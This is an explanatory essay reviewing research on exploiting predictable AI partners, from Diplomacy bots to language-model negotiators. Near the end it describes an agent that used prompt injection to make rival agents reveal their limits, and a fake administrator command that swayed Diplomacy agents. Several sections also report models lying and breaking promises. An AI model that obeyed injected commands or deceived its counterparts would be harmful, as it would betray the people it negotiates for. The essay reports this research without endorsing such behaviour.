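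Zijlstra played against Diplodocus many times, and he says that what he learned helped him match its results for much of one tournament. He had mainly copied its approach, pushing early for areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of protecting his home centres. He does not describe using its habits against it.

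## Have people exploited AI partners they could predict?

The best evidence of people exploiting a bot's habits comes from bots that are weaker than Diplodocus and that anyone can play as often as they like.

Since September 2019, webDiplomacy has let people play no-press games against six bots. The bots are versions of DipNet, an imitation program that Philip Paquette and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games. Unlike Diplodocus, they don't search ahead. Players know that all six opponents are bots and can try the same plan on them repeatedly, which nobody could do in Meta's anonymous tournament.

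### Eight games as Italy

Soon after the bots arrived, a player called Carl Tuckerson described the bot playing Austria as "faithful to a fault" in the forum thread *AI bots on webDiplomacy* (2019). Tuckerson played Italy, left Austria alone and shipped armies east to attack Turkey, an opening known as the Lepanto. Austria never attacked Venice, even when both Italian armies were away in Turkey, and it sometimes supported Italy's attack on Constantinople. Tuckerson then built new armies in Venice and Naples and took two or three Austrian centres. Austria was unprepared every time, although the new armies should have been an obvious warning.

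Tuckerson did this in eight games, winning six and drawing two, and called the behaviour "slightly too exploitable".

If the account is right, Tuckerson did exploit the bot. But the forecast was that Austria would stay loyal, whereas Expert 1 thought Diplodocus-Low's reasons for changing sides were predictable. The eight games show that an agent can be exploitable because it predictably fails to switch sides.

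### Is six out of eight a lot?

The most thorough records come from a player called DougJoe, who had finished 511 games against the bots by February 2024, 73 as each country. The results in *Bot Talk* (2023), another forum thread, add up to 211 solo wins, or 41% of those games.

The table shows DougJoe's results alongside two sets of figures from Gray and colleagues. One is from an experiment in which experts played against six copies of DipNet, with five games per country. The other is the average score of human players on webDiplomacy. The columns measure slightly different things, so it is more useful to compare countries within each column.

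| Country | DougJoe's solos against the bots | Experts' score against six DipNets | Average human score on webDiplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 19% | 40% | 11.0% |
| Germany | 29% | 40% | 15.0% |
| England | 30% | 28% | 12.6% |
| Russia | 38% | 40% | 14.8% |
| France | 44% | 20% | 16.9% |
| Italy | 60% | 60% | 11.6% |
| Turkey | 68% | 45% | 18.2% |

Tuckerson's result seems unremarkable at first, given DougJoe's 60% win rate as Italy. A player who wins 60% of the time will win at least six games out of eight about one time in three. In a 2020 thread started by FxFocus, *49 games against bots results*, DougJoe had also won six of the first eight games as Italy. DougJoe won 38 of the next 65, or 58%.

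However, DougJoe was using much the same plan. In *What is the best country in bot games?*, DougJoe reports playing the Lepanto in each of the first 19 games as Italy, then turning on Austria after conquering Turkey. So the 60% is better read as the result of a second, much longer trial of Tuckerson's plan, with a lower success rate. We can't use it to estimate how often a good player would win as Italy without exploiting Austria's loyalty.

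In the table, the bots seem unusually weak against Italy. Italy has the second-lowest average score among people, but it was DougJoe's second-best country and the experts' best. The experts' figure comes from only five games, and Gray and colleagues don't describe the plan the experts used.

Austria's loyalty is only one possible reason the plan works. Another is that Turkey defends badly. In *What is the best country in bot games?*, a player called Nescio had never seen the Turkish bot block Italy's rather predictable landing in Syria. Austria was also not always loyal, since it attacked DougJoe first in two of the eight games described in the thread started by FxFocus.

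The bots are also bad at stopping a leader. One experienced player in *AI bots on webDiplomacy* won their first three games and found that the bots kept attacking their nearest neighbours while the player passed 14 or 15 centres. This makes a late stab more profitable with any country, because the remaining bots will not unite against the player who made it.

DougJoe does best as Turkey, using a similar plan. The Russian bot rarely attacks Turkey early, so DougJoe leaves it alone for a long time, and says in *Are Bot Games Gunboat?* that the key is choosing when and how to stab it. Another player recommends an alliance followed by a stab for Italy, France and Germany. The bots' weakness may therefore go beyond loyalty to Italy. They seem poor at noticing when a neighbour who has been peaceful for years is about to attack.

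To tell these explanations apart, one player would have to play perhaps a hundred games as Italy, alternating between this plan and other openings. DougJoe had "never tried anything else", at least in the first 19 games.

### Knowing the habits and still losing

Other players describe the bots very differently. In *Are Bot Games Gunboat?*, one player says the bots would rather save a home centre than take a new one, keep trying for a centre after being blocked, and "have no loyalty", even to someone who has helped them.

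This complaint seems to contradict Tuckerson's, but both could be right. A program that copies typical human orders may leave a quiet neighbour alone in one position and attack a helpful one in another. Its apparent loyalty may depend on the countries and the position, and have little to do with favours.

The first two habits should be useful to an opponent. If a bot always rushes back to save its home centres, for example, a player could threaten one to draw its armies away. But the player who listed these habits guesses that they win only about a quarter of their own games. FxFocus won 10 out of 49, and Nescio 32 out of 101. A developer of the site says in *Bot Talk* that he has never beaten the bots. Another player often makes a bot friendly by supporting it, but the bot then grows so quickly that it is too late to stab it.

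So to beat the bots, a player who can predict them must also survive attacks from other neighbours and grow faster than the ally. All these figures are self-reported by people who chose to post, and players with good results may be more eager to share them. But many of the posts link to the games, so readers can check those results.

Players also kept gaining experience against the same bots, which hardly changed. According to a 2020 page of *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, the developers had retrained the bots once to fill gaps in their play, but the bots weren't learning from their games on the site. In December 2023, the developer in *Bot Talk* confirmed that Paquette's original bots were still running. Meta had made stronger no-press bots, but they needed more computing power, and most requests were for easier opponents.

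This may be why DougJoe's results as Italy held steady, at 56% after 50 games and 60% after 73. A person playing Austria would probably have stopped trusting DougJoe long before that. The bots vary their moves from game to game, so DougJoe couldn't have relied on a memorised sequence. But the overall plan kept working.

### A deliberate attempt on SearchBot

Gray and colleagues tried to measure exploitability directly. They define it as how much a player could gain, averaged over the seven countries, by switching from the agent's policy to a best response while the other six players keep using the agent's policy. An exploiter who scores more than the average score of 14.3% has found a weakness.

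SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, so training a program to beat it directly would have taken too much computing time. The researchers instead trained a fast network to copy SearchBot's play without its search, then trained an exploiter to beat six copies of this network. The exploiter scored at least 42%. Another exploiter scored at least 54% against six copies of the imitation program on which SearchBot is built.

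These scores show that both fast programs are highly exploitable. Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly much less exploitable, because the clone is a weaker copy. That is plausible, but nobody trained an exploiter against SearchBot, so the 42% is at best a rough ceiling on what a similar exploiter would achieve against it.

Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who came first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, looked for weaknesses in three bots, including the real SearchBot. They played 35 games against six copies of each bot, starting with the weakest.

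| Six copies of | Experts' average score |
|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% |
| the imitation program behind SearchBot | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

Against SearchBot, the experts scored 40% as France and 0% as every other country, which would be consistent with two outright wins in 35 games. So search seems to have made the bot much harder to exploit.

Still, 35 games is a short trial compared with DougJoe's 511, and the experts had only five attempts with each country. They were champions of full-press Diplomacy, where part of the skill is talking. SearchBot's habit of attacking players whose help it needed against a leader could also hurt it. In one game this helped another player win, and Andrew Goff rated SearchBot's play 2 out of 10. The two experts seem to have had little chance to exploit this weakness, since a player first has to come close to winning.

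Diplodocus searches too, so Tuckerson's obvious build-up in Venice would probably not work against it. The webDiplomacy games show that people can find and repeatedly exploit an AI ally's habits, but not that they could do this to an agent that searches.

### When there is nothing to predict

Laboratory experiments can show whether people exploit an AI because they can predict it or because they feel less obligated to it than to a person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments using four classic games and a new one called Reciprocity. Participants expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated with them less.

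The clearest case is the Trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give each player 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The players get real money for their points.

Each person played once, against either another person or an AI agent that cooperated as often as people did in the same role. The table covers about 1,200 people in the United States and Japan, and also includes a one-round prisoner's dilemma. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) added the results from Japan.

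| Share of people who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The second player in the Trust game already knows that the first has cooperated, whether the first is a person or an AI, so there is nothing left to predict. The 41-point gap in the United States must therefore come from how people felt about the partner. After exploiting an AI, Americans rated their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 for the Japanese.

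Karpus and colleagues write that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, which is a little too strong. Japanese second players also cooperated less with the AI than with humans, by 10 points, and the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 study, says that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". The study's games didn't test this claim, though it may be true. The AI agents were not unconditionally cooperative, and people who played only once could not have learned whether an agent would always cooperate.

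The 2021 study also found that people cooperated less with AI only when this served their own interests. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found more broadly that facing an AI led people to make choices that lowered payoffs in all five games tested. One was a coordination game, where players do best by matching each other. If people do worse there too, part of their reaction to AI partners can't be exploitation, because nobody profits from it.

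### A partner that always cooperates

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, come closer to testing Deroy's claim. They had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with a new partner each time. Before choosing, the partners exchanged messages and often agreed to cooperate. Some people played with other people and the rest with language-model agents of one of three types:

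- Cooperative agents tried to help the other player. They almost always cooperated and kept their promises.
- Fair agents balanced both players' interests, with slightly more weight on their own. They usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise.
- Selfish agents cared only about their own score, and mostly defected.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and broke more promises to them. They rated these agents as more trustworthy than humans, so distrust doesn't explain the lower cooperation or the broken promises.

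People seem to have exploited a known pattern here. Over ten rounds, they could learn that this type of agent always cooperated, and because they met a new partner each time, no agent they had cheated could retaliate. Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment without saying whether the partners were people or machines, and report that the main results stayed the same. A weaker sense of obligation to machines is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although some participants may have guessed what they were talking to.

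The researchers also suggest that occasionally breaking promises helps an agent win cooperation. Their evidence is a curve in which human cooperation rises and then falls as agents break more promises. But the curve combines three types of agent that also wrote different messages and pursued different goals, so promise-breaking may not explain the fair agents' success. An agent that always kept its promises but refused to cooperate with known cheats might have done even better.

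### Seven matches with GPT-5.2

The agents in that experiment could not retaliate because they never met the same person again. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied what happens when an agent can. Between March and June 2026, 234 people played seven matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the rest against other people. Everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. Each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so matches lasted five rounds on average. The AI started each match with no memory of earlier ones.

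If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. People played against the AI in three versions of the game: with no chat, with one chat before each match, and with a chat before every round. The researchers compared these with a version in which two people played each other and chatted before every round.

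They then estimated which strategies people were using. Grim trigger means cooperating until the partner defects, then defecting for the rest of the match.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Tit for tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
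| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Other | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Without chat, the AI was very predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of matches, and tit for tat described about 90% of its play. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the matches, and the person defected first in nearly all of those.

People who seemed to be exploiting the friendly AI were mostly losing money, because it was predictable but not exploitable. Against tit for tat, someone who always cooperates earns 150 points per match on average, someone who defects once and then goes back to cooperating earns 133, and someone who always defects earns 105. At 8 pence a point, always defecting earns £3.60 less than always cooperating in the match that counts for payment.

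Some people may have learned the AI's pattern. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three matches to 52% in the last three. Cooperation between people often increases with experience too, so the rise doesn't prove that they had learned the pattern. But if people had been learning to exploit the AI, cooperation should have fallen.

A single conversation before the match had a much larger effect, and almost eliminated the strategy of always defecting. In about 98% of these conversations, the AI stated a rule for how it would play, typically tit for tat, and it then mostly kept to that rule. People could therefore predict its play, and they cooperated more. But they could also make promises of their own, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from learning the AI's rule. The groups with and without chat were also at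 different universities, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with an AI they can talk to. Their strategy estimates are weak evidence for this, because a person who always cooperates makes the same moves as one who plays tit for tat or grim trigger until somebody defects. When people chatted with the AI before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection, which left few choices that could be used to tell these strategies apart.

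These people also showed no sign of feeling less obligation to a machine. They cooperated with the AI slightly more than others did with humans, though the difference shrank to three points in the last three matches. The experiment had no group of people playing each other without chat, so it can't show whether people cooperated less with a silent AI (49%) than they would have with a silent human.

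One result suggests how someone might have exploited GPT-5.2. When the players chatted before every round, they carried out their threats to punish a defection only half the time. The paper attributes this bluffing to the participants, but its figures combine messages from people and from the AI. Of the roughly 560 sets of messages that contained a threat, only about 14 included one from a person. The 50% rate covers 108 cases, so the AI must have done most of the bluffing.

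Even so, a single defection would probably have lowered the person's score on average. Defecting gains 7 points, but the person loses 30 if the match continues and the AI punishes them for one round while they cooperate. With an 80% chance of another round and a 50% chance of punishment, the average loss from punishment is 12 points. An occasional defection would raise the person's average score only if the chance of punishment were below about 29%.

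### What people expect before they have played

People often have to guess how an AI will behave before they have seen it play. In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, asked 72 students in groups of three to each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of their group's average won £3. If all three students expect low guesses, and expect each other to do the same, the only stable outcome is for everyone to choose zero.

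The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Many of those who switched to zero had shown the best strategic reasoning in other tasks. Some said they expected the language models to reason well, and others said they expected the models to cooperate, perhaps by settling on zero and sharing the prize.

Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, actually chose 50. They are now very old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would play. But it shows that people can be confident in quite different theories about an AI and all be wrong.

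The security researcher Bruce Schneier discussed the study in an April 2026 blog post, *Human Trust of AI Agents*. But the students did not need to trust the models in the sense of making themselves vulnerable, and they lost no money when their forecasts were wrong. When the other two players both choose 50, any lower number wins, so a student who chose zero because they expected the models to play brilliantly won the same £3 as one who expected weaker play and chose 33.

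## Are language-model negotiators predictable, and does it cost them?

GPT-5.2 played something close to tit for tat against people who could not talk to it, and those who tried to take advantage of it mostly lost money. Researchers have tested dozens of language models in repeated games, Diplomacy and bargaining, mostly against each other and sometimes against simple programs or people. Many models have a recognisable style, and some styles score badly against certain opponents. But a bad score doesn't show that anyone exploited a predictable habit, because a negotiator can also lose when it miscounts or when the other side makes a move that would have worked against anybody.

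### Three companies, three styles

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, repeated Axelrod's tournaments with language models among the players. A typical tournament began with 24 players, who played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Twenty followed standard rules such as tit for tat, and the other four were language models from Google and OpenAI. The last of the seven tournaments added a model from Anthropic. All the models received the same prompt. After each of five phases, the players that scored well multiplied and the worst could die out.

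Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this was disastrous for them. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to resume cooperating after an opponent defected. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals, including OpenAI's model.

How much a player loses by playing cooperatively depends on how soon the match is likely to end, which Payne and Alloui-Cros varied. The table shows a player's average payoff against grim trigger, a strategy that always defects once its opponent has defected. These averages don't account for the limit of 30 rounds per match.

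| Chance that the match ends after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

A cooperative model does badly in the shortest matches because defecting is the better move against almost anyone, not because the model is predictable. Opponents can gain by defecting without knowing anything about the model.

One of the standard rules was designed to learn its opponent's strategy. It estimated whether the opponent was playing tit for tat, grim trigger, always cooperate or always defect, and then played the best response to the most likely one. It did well throughout, but it earned its points against simple rules as well as language models, so its success doesn't show that it had learned how the language models play.

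The models also wrote an explanation for each move, almost 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models often identify which rule they are facing and adjust to it. One published example is evidence against this. On its fourth move against a forgiving version of tit for tat, Gemini wrote that the opponent had cooperated once and defected twice and would probably defect again, so it defected too. But this rule defects only in reply to a defection, so Gemini must have caused both defections. Qwen3 made the same mistake in the reasoning trace from *SODE*, where it treated its opponent's behaviour as fixed.

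Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with cheap models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts were identical, so the differences in style come from the models themselves. But the next OpenAI model may not be as trusting as the two tested here.

### Which promises a model keeps

In June 2025 the online publication Every launched public Diplomacy games played by 18 language models. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes OpenAI's o3 as scheming and manipulative, and Claude as often choosing peace over victory. It says the most successful models had learned to lie and betray. This suggests that Claude's peaceful play helped its rivals, but these are impressions from watching the games.

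*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) measures some of these styles. In its standard test, a model plays France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral Small, a small open model. For four models, the study also tracked France's promises over eight games each. GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, then judged whether France's next orders kept them.

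| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to stay out of the way | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| not to attack | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| to join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| to support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Anyone who knew these rates could predict better than chance whether a model would keep a promise. Assuming that Gemini 2.5 Flash would keep every promise would be right about 66% of the time, while expecting it to keep the first two kinds and break the other two would be right about 76% of the time. For Kimi K2, the same method raises accuracy from 49% to 64%. These figures slightly overstate how well a forecaster would do, because they use the same games that produced the rates.

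It is less clear what a neighbour could gain from such a forecast. Knowing that a promise of support is probably worthless mainly helps the neighbour avoid relying on it. Knowing that Gemini usually keeps its promises not to attack is more useful, because the neighbour could leave the border empty and send those units elsewhere, or prepare to betray Gemini without being attacked first. Duffy and colleagues did not test whether anyone could do this.

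The models also may not have intended to break all these promises. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and between 6% and 14% of the models' orders in the standard test were invalid. Support orders are especially easy to get wrong because they must name the other unit's exact move. To check the judge, the researchers compared GPT-4o's judgments at different randomness settings. They agreed on 84% of 50 messages, which shows that the judge was fairly consistent but doesn't show that it was right.

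Duffy and colleagues also wondered whether being liked could hold a model back. o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army, while Kimi K2, the other top scorer, did not. Perhaps o3 was reluctant to take centres from its friends. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages, but by only 0.65 points with them. The score adds up the last year that the model survived to, its centres and a bonus for an early win. This fits the idea, but judging by the reported p-values, the change of about 2.5 points has a standard error of almost 3, so it could easily be chance.

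### The same model with different instructions

A language model's style also depends on its prompt. With a basic prompt, 58.9% of Mistral Small's orders were holds, which keep a unit where it is. Duffy and colleagues then rewrote the instructions in three steps. In the last version, they called the model's units conquistadors and told it that holding never wins, and the share of holds fell to 24.1%. With the same aggressive prompt, Devstral Small won nine out of ten games as France instead of three.

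A neighbour who had learned to expect Mistral Small to be passive would therefore badly misjudge it under new instructions. Meta's tournament created a similar problem when the organisers replaced a bot that players had been studying, but changing a prompt takes only minutes. Kimi K2's behaviour also varied with its opponents. It wrote aggressive messages to weak players and became more restrained against strong ones.

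Training can also change how a model negotiates. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 negotiations from human games on webDiplomacy and had three small open models write the next message in a player's place. Another model checked each message for eight tactics, such as proposing moves, sharing information, apologising and paying compliments. All three models used a different mix of tactics from people, and were especially poor at imitating how people give their own opinions and reassure each other. Further training on messages from successful human players brought their mix closer to that of people.

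Such differences might help an opponent recognise a model, but the study didn't test whether they put the model at a disadvantage, because the models only wrote messages and never played. In the human games, players who used more of these tactics gained more centres, but the link is fairly weak. A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. Part of the link may also arise because players who are doing well have more moves to discuss.

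### Giving too much away

A 2026 workshop paper, *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, tests whether a model's style puts it at a disadvantage. It uses auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough for the researchers to calculate the equilibrium and compare the models' play with it. The models also faced rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to pressure and were vulnerable to anchoring, in which an extreme opening offer pulls the final deal towards it.

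Only the comparison with adversarial opponents bears on exploitability, because a player can depart from an equilibrium without losing by it. In a public goods game, for example, each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. The equilibrium is usually to pay nothing, but the group does better if everyone pays in. Even when a model loses to a tough opponent, the opponent may push hard against everyone rather than having learned how this model behaves.

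Concessions are especially hard to interpret when models bargain only with copies of themselves. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, playing 144 games in all. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours. The researchers then replayed the same games with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (both May 2024 versions) or a program written for the game.

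In the three-colour version of the game, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain from trade and groups of GPT-4o achieved 62%. Gemini did worse in every version, at 42% to 45%, and the purpose-built program did best, at 74% to 80%. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and the other models usually accepted.

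This generosity hardly shows in a group's total. Suppose blue chips are worth 20 cents to Ann and 90 cents to Ben:

| Ann's offer | Ann gains | Ben gains | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| two blue for two green | 60 cents | 80 cents | $1.40 |
| two blue for one green | 10 cents | $1.30 | $1.40 |

Ann gives up 50 cents in the second trade, but the total is the same. If Ben is equally generous on his turn, Ann may get it all back. She would lose it to a partner who never returns the favour.

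Qian and colleagues never put people and models in the same group, so their results describe the models' negotiating style but not how much they lose by it. The researchers warn that tougher opponents could exploit this style, which is plausible but untested. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) overstates the study by citing it as evidence of what models do when negotiating with humans. The same paper cites an earlier study by Schneider and colleagues for the claim that people can easily exploit models by being persistent. That would be closer to real exploitation, because a person who finds that refusing works can keep refusing.

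Anchoring also appears with newer models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain deals between models, including Gemini 3 Pro. When the buyer made the first offer, the payment terms stayed close to that offer, although the quantity moved to the efficient level. The effect was weaker when the seller went first. A buyer who knew this might gain by opening with a very low payment, but that would need to be tested.

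Unlike studies that find models soft, *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, found them rigid compared with human negotiators. The four models it tested opened at the extremes of the possible range and aimed for the same result whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. This style is easy to predict, but whether it costs the model anything depends on the opponent. If a model selling a car always settles near $9,000, it gives up about $2,000 when the buyer would have paid $11,000, and it loses the sale when the buyer has been offered a similar car for $8,000.

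### GPT-5 against business students

Shah and colleagues also report that better models don't negotiate better. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found large differences between models, and their best one was competitive with trained people. They gave GPT-5 and students on an MBA negotiation course two business-school teaching cases, and measured how the two sides split the value a deal created.

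In the first case, a property sale in which only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the value over 68 deals. In the second, a job offer with seven issues to settle, the students took 53.8% over 40 deals, which did not differ significantly from an even split. The students had received coaching on this kind of negotiation just before the second case.

GPT-5 therefore doesn't seem to give too much away, at least to people who have had little chance to study it. The 60.3% may overstate its skill, because the students always played the seller in the first case, and Zhu and colleagues had no games between two students to show how buyers and sellers usually fare in it.

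Some older models may have done badly because of poor arithmetic rather than a soft negotiating style. In more than 25,000 negotiations between models, Zhu and colleagues checked whether each model calculated the value of its deals correctly. GPT-4.1 did so in 5.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 in all of them. Models seldom accepted a deal worse than walking away, partly because the researchers had first screened out models that failed a similar test. ERNIE 4.5 accepted such deals most often, about 5% of the time.

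The models also differed in how often they lied, from 11.3% for Grok 4 to 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying was often more common in negotiations over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50.4% in price-only negotiations and 23.3% in negotiations over several issues. An opponent who knew this should be more sceptical of its claims when only the price is at stake.

Zhu and colleagues say that lying more than one's opponent is strongly associated with getting a larger share of the value, but the effect is small. A one-unit difference in lie rate, presumably the difference between never lying and always lying, goes with a share about 3.2 percentage points larger. On that scale, Gemini 3 Pro's extra lies would gain it less than one percentage point over Grok 4.

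Smaller models still make basic mistakes. In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), seven cheap models played a card game of auctions and bluffing. In 172 of the 242 games, one model faced three simple scripts, so an average player would win a quarter of the time. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won half. GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each won between 0% and 14%.

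The best script tracked every card, estimated how much money each player had left, and bid just above what its rivals could afford. The models had the same information but didn't use it nearly as well. The weaker ones overbid, raised their own bids and started trades when they had no money. The script didn't learn any model's habits, so these results show poor play rather than exploitation.

### One Llama among four others

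Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied larger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five played six games of ten rounds each, with 20 repetitions of each of 126 set-ups. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, told the others what it would do, and then chose its action, which did not have to match what it had announced.

The largest losses came in a game about splitting a restaurant bill. An expensive meal is worth 5 points more than a cheap one to the person who eats it, but adds 1.2 points to what each of the five diners pays. Ordering it therefore leaves a diner 3.8 points better off, whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, they get 2 points each, instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap one.

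| Group | Each model's average score |
|---|---|
| five Llamas | 2.99 |
| five GPT-5.2s | 2.00 |
| one Claude and four GPT-5.2s | 2.00 for all |
| one Llama and four GPT-5.2s | Llama 0.82, the others 2.37 |
| one Llama and four Claudes | Llama 0.02, the others 2.62 |

Llama's willingness to order the cheap meal helped it a lot among other Llamas and hurt it badly among the other models. Ordering the cheap meal departs from the equilibrium in every group, so we can't tell from the departure alone whether the habit hurts Llama.

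The scores in the mixed groups are almost exactly what we would expect if the majority always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The majority profited from Llama's cheap orders but didn't need to predict them, because the expensive meal was the best choice whatever the others ordered. The gap in scores was there from the first round, before the models could have learned anything about each other.

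The evidence of exploitation would be stronger if GPT-5.2 and Claude had falsely announced cheap meals more often when a Llama was present. Shi and colleagues explain the losses in a similar way, arguing that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two treat them as mere talk. Their explanation is supported by the fact that Llama did even worse when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements. But it doesn't fit the groups made up only of Llamas, where each one ordered a cheap meal even though the others had announced expensive ones.

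Llama's failure to adapt is easier to show. After every round it saw what the others had ordered and rated how much it trusted them, but the gap lasted all ten rounds. Someone who met such a model again could count on it to keep losing.

A model's honesty in one game poorly predicted its honesty in another. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2, the model broke 96.7% of its announcements in the restaurant game but 15.3% in a game that rewards coordination. Claude ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%. When there are only two options, a model that breaks its word 98.6% of the time is very easy to predict, because the others can expect the opposite of whatever it announces. A model that breaks its word about half the time is much harder to predict.

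The game also matters more than the company that made the model. GPT-5.2 almost always began by cooperating when it played the prisoner's dilemma with people, but in the meal-ordering game it chose the expensive meal in every round. That differs greatly from the trusting play that Payne and Alloui-Cros described in OpenAI models a year earlier. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the newest full-size models in these experiments, and later models may play differently.

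### Finding a weakness and using it

Tests between models may make them look harder to exploit than they are, because the opponents are often bad at using what they know. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that a model often fails to take advantage even when it knows the worst deal the other side would accept. This doesn't seem to be because models ignore their opponents. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that in repeated rock-paper-scissors, the strongest models track an opponent's behaviour in much more detail than people do.

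People who design negotiating agents can look for weaknesses more deliberately. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. The agents bargained with each other about 120,000 times, over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. Beforehand, entrants could test how different prompts fared against each other.

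GPT-4.5 rated how warm and how dominant each prompt told its agent to be. Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each one than colder agents. In the tenancy and job negotiations, the extra deals still earned them more points overall. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, but the two sides together created less value.

The warm agents may have scored lower per deal because they also reached less valuable deals with difficult opponents, rather than because opponents took advantage of them. Suppose a warm and a cold agent would each get 60 points from an easy opponent, but only the warm agent can reach a deal with a difficult opponent, for 30 points. The warm agent then averages 45 points per deal and the cold agent 60, although the warm agent has earned more in total (90 points against 60) and conceded nothing extra to anyone.

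One entry did exploit its opponents through prompt injection, which means putting commands into a message in the hope that the model reading it will obey them. The commands made other agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever an opponent then proposed something worse than that, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept less. It claimed more value than any other agent in the competition.

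Its designer found a predictable weakness in the other agents and profited from it, which most of the other studies fail to show. The weakness was that these agents gave away their limits to anyone who knew how to ask, and they could have done so whether their negotiating style was warm or dominant, generous or stubborn.

Duffy and colleagues found a similar weakness in Diplomacy. They set up a position in which six countries, all played by Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. Another model, playing Turkey, had one round of negotiations to change their minds. Lies got a country to stop calling Turkey an enemy 11% of the time, and a fake command from an administrator did so 31% of the time. The test ended before Turkey could take any centres.

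Despite its success, the injecting agent didn't win the MIT competition, because the final ranking included opponents' ratings of the experience, and its ratings were in the bottom 4% of all agents. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so no opponent could refuse to deal with it again. The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before each negotiation, and its prompt included safeguards to stop opponents from learning its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents, while its opponents were among the most satisfied in the competition.

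## Can an agent be dependable without being exploitable?

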